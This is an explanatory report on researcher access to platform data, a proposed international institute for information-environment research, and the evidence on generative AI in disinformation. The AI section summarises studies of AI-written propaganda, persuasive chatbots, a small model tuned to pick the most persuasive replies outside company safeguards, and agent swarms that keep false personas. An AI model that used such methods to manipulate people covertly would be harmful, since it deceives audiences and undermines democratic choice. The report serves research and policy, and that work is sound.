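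Meta now offers the Meta Content Library. According to SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*, researchers must analyse its data either in Meta's own secure environment or in one run by SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan. SOMAR also offers data from the 2020 election study. Like the Census Bureau's secure centres, this arrangement helps protect privacy, but it can be hard to use. In a survey reported in Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, a respondent from Taiwan could not connect the library to research systems that had taken considerable time and money to build. A secure environment for one company's data also makes it hard to follow an operation onto another company's platform, which was a main reason for proposing a common centre.

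The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made giving researchers access to platform data a legal duty, which Political Communication's *Letter from the Editor* calls historic. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the company a formal request. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

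Both routes are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, and the second also covers research on measures against those risks. A study of only a Brazilian election would therefore probably not qualify. Companies can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

The procedure for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to produce results from it. That same month, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard to get, and in December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to it.

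### What companies would report about themselves

Researchers also need to know what data a company holds before they can ask for it. In *Time for Transparency From Digital Platforms, But What Does That Really Mean?*, Tworek and Wanless (2022) noted that many transparency proposals did not specify what companies should disclose or why. PCIO then reviewed 98 proposals and eleven regulations or government policies, and consulted a working group for a year.

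The result was a framework by Lai, Shiffman and Wanless (2023), in *Operational Reporting By Online Services*. Operational reporting means the regular release of aggregated information about how a service works and what it does. It excludes data on individual users. The framework has eight categories:

| Category | Examples of what a service would report |
|---|---|
| Users | Age, location and interests of groups of users; who buys advertisements and whom they target |
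| Platform design | What recommendation algorithms try to maximise, and how the company tests them |
| Policies and enforcement | How rules change, how often the company enforces them, and its error rates |
| Internal research | Findings on how the platform and its countermeasures affect users |
| Outside requests for action | Who asks for removals, and how often the company agrees |
| Requests for data | Who seeks personal data, for what purpose, and how many requests succeed |
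| Terms of service and privacy | How the terms change, and whether users can choose to have their data studied |
| Third parties | Which advertising firms, fact-checkers and researchers have continuing access to user data |

Lai and colleagues wanted reports on a "regular and consistent basis" but did not say how often. They thought regulators should see more detail than the public, because an operator could use a full account of a platform's defences to evade them. They did not specify exactly who should see what, or which categories should come first. They also wanted an independent body to audit the reports.

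The category on internal research could do the most to fill the gap in evidence about countermeasures, but Lai and colleagues would exclude product testing from it to protect trade secrets. They also ask how companies classify A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. A test of whether a warning label reduces sharing is both a product test and a study of a countermeasure, so a company could use the exclusion to withhold the results that outsiders most need.

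Tworek and Wanless warned that requiring platforms to report deletions might encourage them to delete more content automatically to look effective.

PCIO could compare its ideal reporting system with a real one, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. In March 2020 Pamment had found that companies' reports under the first version were inconsistent and that each company described the problem in its own terms. The EU strengthened the Code in 2022. *Operational Reporting in Practice* (Lai and Yadav, 2023) examined the first two rounds of platform reports under the new version. Six of the eight companies in the first round gave some measure of impact, but such measures made up only 13 percent of those Lai and Yadav coded, and a similar share in the second round. The Code mainly called for data on actions, such as the number of accounts removed, and impressions, such as the number of people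 who saw a label.

Among the better examples, TikTok reported how often users cancelled a share after seeing an "unverified content" label, and Meta reported the percentage of users who did not click through to posts with fact-checking labels. Lai and Yadav counted both as measures of impact, but neither figure shows an effect without a comparison. If 90 percent of users ignore a labelled post, the label may have deterred them, or 90 percent may ignore similar posts without labels. Publishing aggregate results of companies' A/B tests, as Lai and Yadav suggest, would address this problem.

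The reports were also hard to use. Companies published them as PDFs rather than in a format suited to analysis, and differences between services made comparison difficult. Google did not complete the section on manipulative behaviour in the first round, because its internal records did not fit the template, but it completed the section in the second. Twitter left the Code in May 2023. By that November, Lai and Yadav knew of only one research report that had made much use of the material.

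The Code has since become a formal code of conduct under the DSA, and Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) covers the first round of reports since that change. Lai and Yadav expected the DSA to bring outside audits of companies' compliance with the Code. These audits would provide an independent check, which PCIO's framework had no body to carry out.

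### The case for a CERN of the information environment

Even with good access, each research team would still have to store, clean and analyse the data. *A CERN Model for Studying the Information Environment* (Wanless and Shapiro, 2022) proposed sharing that work through an Institute for Research on the Information Environment (IRIE). The institute would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, which 23 member states then ran together.

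They argue that most grants support a single project and rarely cover professional engineers or lasting equipment. Each team therefore builds its own software for collecting and processing data, often with graduate students who have little engineering experience. Much of this software is similar, but few teams design it for others to reuse. Shapiro again argued in a later talk, Princeton CITP's *Research Infrastructure for the Information Environment* (2025), that nobody maintains systems that would help the whole field but cost too much for any one laboratory.

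The next premise is that sharing engineers and equipment would be cheaper. This is plausible, especially for video, which needs far more storage and computing power than text. Many researchers avoided these demands by studying only transcripts. However, Wanless and Shapiro did not estimate what IRIE would cost or how much money was wasted on duplicated work. They argued only that IRIE would cost much less than governments routinely spend on other scientific instruments. Sharing a system also adds a risk, because a mistake in its data could affect every study that uses it.

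Finally, they argued that international control would protect the institute's independence, because a member country that became authoritarian could not take over the institute for its own purposes. International control would protect less against interests that members share. Democracies also run covert influence operations, as the American campaign in Iraq showed, and several members might prefer that the institute not study their own.

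A council would oversee the institute. It would begin as a group of leaders working on questions such as ethics, data law and research priorities. Later it might have equal numbers of rotating members from universities, civil society and participating governments. Technology companies would attend as observers without control, a much smaller role than in the 2020 proposal. Only countries committed to liberal democracy could join, and each would pay an annual contribution, possibly based on its GDP. Companies could give an endowment, researchers might pay for access from their grants, and the institute could also raise money from donors and training courses.

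Wanless and Shapiro acknowledged that physicists had agreed on many fundamental principles by the time scientists planned CERN, whereas researchers on the information environment still lacked shared definitions and struggled with basic observation. They saw this as a further reason to create the institute, which could bring the disciplines together. This argument is reasonable for a shared archive, because researchers can apply different definitions of disinformation to the same posts. It is less convincing for a single large instrument, because its builders would need to agree on what it should measure.

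Data ownership is a harder problem for the analogy. CERN produces its own particle collisions, but most of the data IRIE would need belongs to companies or concerns private individuals. Even without a vote on the council, a company could weaken the institute by closing a data tool, and several companies closed such tools soon afterwards. Wanless and Shapiro were relying on the DSA to start opening platform data in 2024, more than a year before the procedure for internal data took effect.

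### What came of the plan

In June 2022, Carnegie and Princeton announced a year-long effort to design IRIE (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Wanless and Shapiro wrote that November that they hoped to launch the first tools in autumn 2023. They thought that, with the right support, the institute could become a physical place within months, although CERN had taken more than four years to go from its first public call to the start of construction. They also conceded that winning over governments could take years.

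The institute does not appear to exist yet. On its 2026 project page, the Carnegie Endowment still argues that the field needs its own CERN, but lists no site, member country or opening date. Wanless is still campaigning to create it, according to her Carnegie biography.

Princeton's Accelerator, a smaller initiative led by Shapiro, collects samples of activity on Telegram and YouTube and provides secure tools for analysing them. Princeton SPIA's *‘The Accelerator’ Initiative at SPIA Develops Tools* (2026) reported in May that nearly 40 people had tested the tools the previous year and that more than a dozen research teams were starting to use them. Before the Iran war, the Accelerator collected a large volume of Farsi messages on Telegram, which Iran bans but many Iranians still use. Teams are studying foreign influence campaigns, threats from generative AI, mental health and online gambling.

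The Accelerator puts the argument for shared engineering into practice, but it does not test the argument for international control. It has partner organisations around the world, but its money comes from Princeton, companies, foundations and private donors rather than member governments. It aims to spare researchers the weeks or months they spend preparing data. Princeton SPIA gives no figures for the time or money the Accelerator has saved so far.

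The developers used stratified sampling, dividing posts and videos into groups and sampling each group at a different rate. They could not just pick content at random, because a tiny share of it often attracts most of the attention.

In an invented example, a platform has 1,010 videos with a million views in total. Ten popular videos have 80,000 views each, and the other 1,000 have 200 views each. A researcher wants to check a sample of the videos for false claims. Picking 101 at random would carry about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten popular videos, which account for 80 percent of views, so the researcher takes all ten and a random 100 of the others.

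| Group | Videos | Total views | Videos sampled | Sampled videos with false claims | Estimated views of videos with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10 | 800,000 | 10 | 4 | 320,000 |
| Other | 1,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 10 | 20,000 |

Each popular video represents only itself, while each of the others in the sample represents ten videos. The ten less popular videos with false claims therefore represent 100 videos, with 20,000 views in total. The researcher estimates that false claims appear in 104 of the 1,010 videos, or about 10 percent, but that those videos receive 34 percent of all views. Counting the sample without weighting would give 14 out of 110, or 13 percent, which is wrong for both the share of videos and the share of views. The method requires some knowledge of each video's popularity before sampling, and a video that becomes popular later may end up in the wrong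 group.

The Accelerator also follows copyright law and platforms' terms of service, so companies could restrict what it collects by changing their terms. It stores YouTube descriptions and comments but not the videos, and therefore cannot yet solve the problem of studying images, which Wanless and Shapiro raised in 2022.

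## Generative AI and disinformation

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. Fears about its use in disinformation rest on four claims, namely that it makes false content cheaper, more realistic, more closely tailored to each reader, and more effective at changing what people think or do. Evidence for the first three does not establish the fourth, because effectiveness also depends on the audience, including whether anyone sees or hears the content.

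### The 2024 case against alarm

Bateman and Jackson ended their January 2024 guide to countermeasures with a chapter on generative AI, which they thought "might not be a game changer". They accepted that it would lower costs and help people who lacked skills in translation or video production. But they gave four reasons to doubt that this would transform disinformation:

- Realism is often not the main reason people believe something. Repetition, a good story, apparent authority and group loyalty can matter more.
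- Advertisers already spend heavily on personalised messages, and studies have found only modest effects.
- Propagandists had rarely tried political deepfakes, meaning fabricated recordings of real people, and those they tried had largely failed.
- Defenders can use AI too, for example to sort claims for fact-checkers or find networks of fake accounts.

Their main examples of failed deepfakes were videos of Presidents Zelenskyy and Putin that hackers got onto television news in Ukraine and Russia during the war. Neither seemed to persuade many people, perhaps because viewers trusted the national authorities who debunked them. But two videos are a small sample, and a president can reach the whole country with a denial. A local candidate might find it harder to rebut a fake recording just before a vote.

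### Cheaper content

Some of the best evidence on the use of AI to produce disinformation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. It used invented journalists and helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles before and after 20 September 2023, when it adopted AI. Until then the operators had copied articles almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. Afterwards they used a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, including one that said the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

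The study covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the operators began using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and on a wider range of topics. Copying had already taken little effort, so faster writing was probably not the only gain. AI let the operators take mainstream articles, add the slant they wanted and disguise the copying. They also used it to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

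Wack and colleagues then asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were not significantly more or less persuasive than the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. AI therefore seems to have helped the site publish more without a noticeable loss of quality.

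Lower costs may also bring in new operators. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a disinformation-detection company, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that many more firms could now afford to offer disinformation services. But these operations involve more than writing. Russia's Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 to produce almost 1,000 items a week at its height during the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) appeared to employ at least hundreds of people even though it used AI. Its staff ran thousands of fake accounts, forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics. Each worker may have achieved far more than one did in 2016, but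 there isn't enough evidence to tell.

### Realism, authority and repetition

Bateman and Jackson's doubts about realism have held up fairly well for text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which people read AI-written messages about public policies. Researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human had. On average, the messages moved readers' views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about one point smaller for those told that an AI had written the message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

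An argument for a policy can persuade people regardless of who wrote it, while a fake recording persuades mainly by convincing viewers that an event took place. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deepfakes, but it suggests that labelling AI text will not do much to protect readers from the arguments in it.

Some operators put more effort into looking authoritative than into producing realistic AI content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favorably. The operators mainly used ChatGPT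 to write social media posts promoting the site.

AI can also help with repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers campaigns that use AI to reword one message many times and post the versions from different accounts. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly, and varied wording could make one operator look like many independent voices. This is a weakness in the 2024 argument, because if repetition and authority matter more than realism, AI could still make disinformation more effective by making both easier to produce.

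### Persuasion by conversation

Bateman and Jackson were right to doubt personalisation, but they did not consider what would happen if people could argue with the propaganda. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

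Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Conversation mattered much more, and was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than techniques such as storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values.

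Operators do not need the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to choose, from at least twelve possible replies, the one likely to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a system without a company's safeguards.

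The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, almost 30 percent of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But the false claims were probably not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. An influence operation could therefore benefit from conversational AI while using little disinformation.

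Newer models have also outperformed a standard campaign method. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video that supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. The video increased support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The comparison favours the chatbots somewhat, because the video lasted a minute at most while the typical conversation had seven turns. But a campaign that could get people to talk to a chatbot would care about the total effect when choosing between the two.

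AI can also change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. An influence operation might therefore achieve more by getting sympathisers to act than by trying to change opponents' minds.

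These results seriously weaken the inference that AI persuasion has modest effects because microtargeting does. They do not show how much an operation could achieve outside an experiment, because the researchers paid people to take part. In related experiments during the American, Canadian and Polish elections, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A covert operator would not have to disclose that aim, but would have to find people willing to discuss politics with a stranger for several minutes.

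### Operations and AI agents in 2026

Finding an audience is still the main difficulty for the operations OpenAI has exposed. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven posts for X with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different accounts. One received over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the account's popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI, which fits Ferrara's finding that outside users supply most of an operation's reach.

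The company rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity that stays on a single platform) to six (the greatest impact). It put the Burke Institute at the lower end of category three, meaning its content had reached several platforms with some sign of a real audience. A pro-Russian campaign in Africa barely reached category four by placing articles on established news websites. Many of the articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not appear to exist. The campaign had little success on Facebook.

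These ratings measure spread, not changes in belief. OpenAI also sees only part of the activity in influence operations and has a commercial interest in finding that its products were not decisive. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the Chinese operators apparently went ahead without it.

AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, could make it easier to reach people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned of swarms of agents that imitate human social behaviour. Such a swarm could join existing online communities, maintain separate identities for months and adjust its posts based on the responses. People would not need to open a chatbot to encounter it, and it could make a fringe opinion look popular even if its arguments persuaded no one.

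The technology needed for autonomous influence operations is largely available in late 2026. Models can write in many languages, maintain a persona and coordinate with other agents. Operators have begun to automate work beyond writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked for code to handle logins and manage interactions across several platforms. But in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people providing strategy and local knowledge and AI providing volume and translation.

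Defenders have gained new abilities too. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, far more than people could have checked by hand. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Operators who use a company's model leave records that can expose them, as happened with the Burke Institute, but those who run models on their own computers do not. Chatbots used to correct false beliefs need to appear impartial, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased.

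### Four questions for measuring change

Carnegie's Information Environment Project asked what evidence would show that AI had changed anything. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on generative AI's harms to the information environment. More than a third warned of damage to democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine relied on one-off experiments, such as asking people to tell AI content from human work. The larger studies of 2025 and 2026 have filled part of this gap, but most are also experiments on paid participants.

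The project then held a workshop where sixteen investigators and researchers identified seven areas of concern: healthcare, the legal system, scams, child sexual abuse material, information during natural disasters, elections, and intimate images made without consent. For each area, they considered what observable change AI might cause and how to measure it. The workshop raised four questions.

People can look for visible errors in AI-generated content, and software can search for statistical signs of it, but neither method is fully reliable. Another approach is to record where content came from. An AI company can watermark its output, or a camera can attach a cryptographic record showing that a picture is authentic. But others can remove or fake watermarks, and makers of freely available models may not add them. Requiring proof of origin could also favour the largest AI companies. Bateman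 and Jackson pointed out that even a sound system helps only if audiences trust it.

To measure AI's effects, researchers need a baseline from before its use. Fraud investigators have long recorded financial losses, but most evidence on influence operations consists of separate case studies that are hard to combine.

A national debate is more sprawling and less controlled than a hospital, which can record when doctors use AI and what happens to their patients. The debate has many more participants, and no one keeps a complete record of it.

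Factors other than disinformation can influence how people behave. After a disaster warning, for example, people may stay at home because of a false post, because they have no car, or because they never received the warning.

False information about polling places is one of the easier kinds of election disinformation to measure. Misleading voters this way is illegal in the United States, so states have some records of it. Researchers can also ask people which information they relied on. In the hypothetical example below, researchers survey 2,000 people in one county who had intended to vote and count those who did not vote because they went to the wrong place.

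| Question | What the researchers find | Missed votes they might attribute to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sixteen people missed the vote, nine of them after following a notice traced to an AI tool | 9 |
| Baseline | Ten people missed the vote at the previous election, before such notices appeared | 6 |
| Type of system | Officials know the correct locations and who voted, but notices also spread in private messages | 6, with less confidence |
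| Other influences | In similar counties without AI notices, the number rose from ten to thirteen, perhaps because officials moved polling places | 3 |

Nine people followed an AI-made notice, but AI may have caused only three additional missed votes, because some of the nine might have gone to the wrong place anyway. Numbers this small could also differ by chance, so a real study would need a larger sample. Lai and colleagues suggest counting the people who would have voted if they had received reliable information, which measures the harm done by the false notices rather than the change caused by AI.

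The DC Weekly study has strong evidence of AI use because the operators left traces of the model's instructions in published articles. More careful operators would be harder to catch. The study also has a strong baseline, since Wack and colleagues had a nearly complete record of what the site had published. Output had dropped in the two months before the site adopted AI, so they compared later output with the busier months before the drop to avoid exaggerating the increase.

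AI's effect on a single website is easier to isolate than its effect on the site's audience. The survey measured how people responded to articles researchers gave them, not how many Americans came across one or what they did afterwards. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated it. But the rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real news outlet, so the story's spread doesn't measure AI's effect.

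The study's main weakness is that it cannot fully separate the effects of AI from other influences. The operators changed their sources when they adopted AI, and they may have changed their staff or budget too. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks later, which affected the news. Wack and colleagues accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine when they examined the site's growing attention to crime and guns, but they could not rule out changes inside the operation. The study is therefore good evidence that AI helped a propaganda site produce more, but weak evidence about its effect on the public.

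### Acting before the evidence is complete

Wack and colleagues nonetheless called for immediate action. Measuring harm takes years, AI develops quickly, and a later study cannot restore a vote that someone lost because of a false notice. Lai and colleagues answer that policies made without measurement may miss the most serious problems or leave people worse off. For example, a government that relied on AI labels to make AI propaganda less persuasive might believe it had dealt with the problem when the labels had done little to reduce it.

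Doing nothing is also a policy with unmeasured effects. Some measures don't depend on knowing how many people an operation has persuaded. For example, a platform can remove a fake news outlet because it deceives people about who runs it. The case for waiting for better evidence is stronger when a measure would restrict lawful speech or give large AI companies an advantage. Even then, governments could start collecting baseline data before a new rule takes effect.
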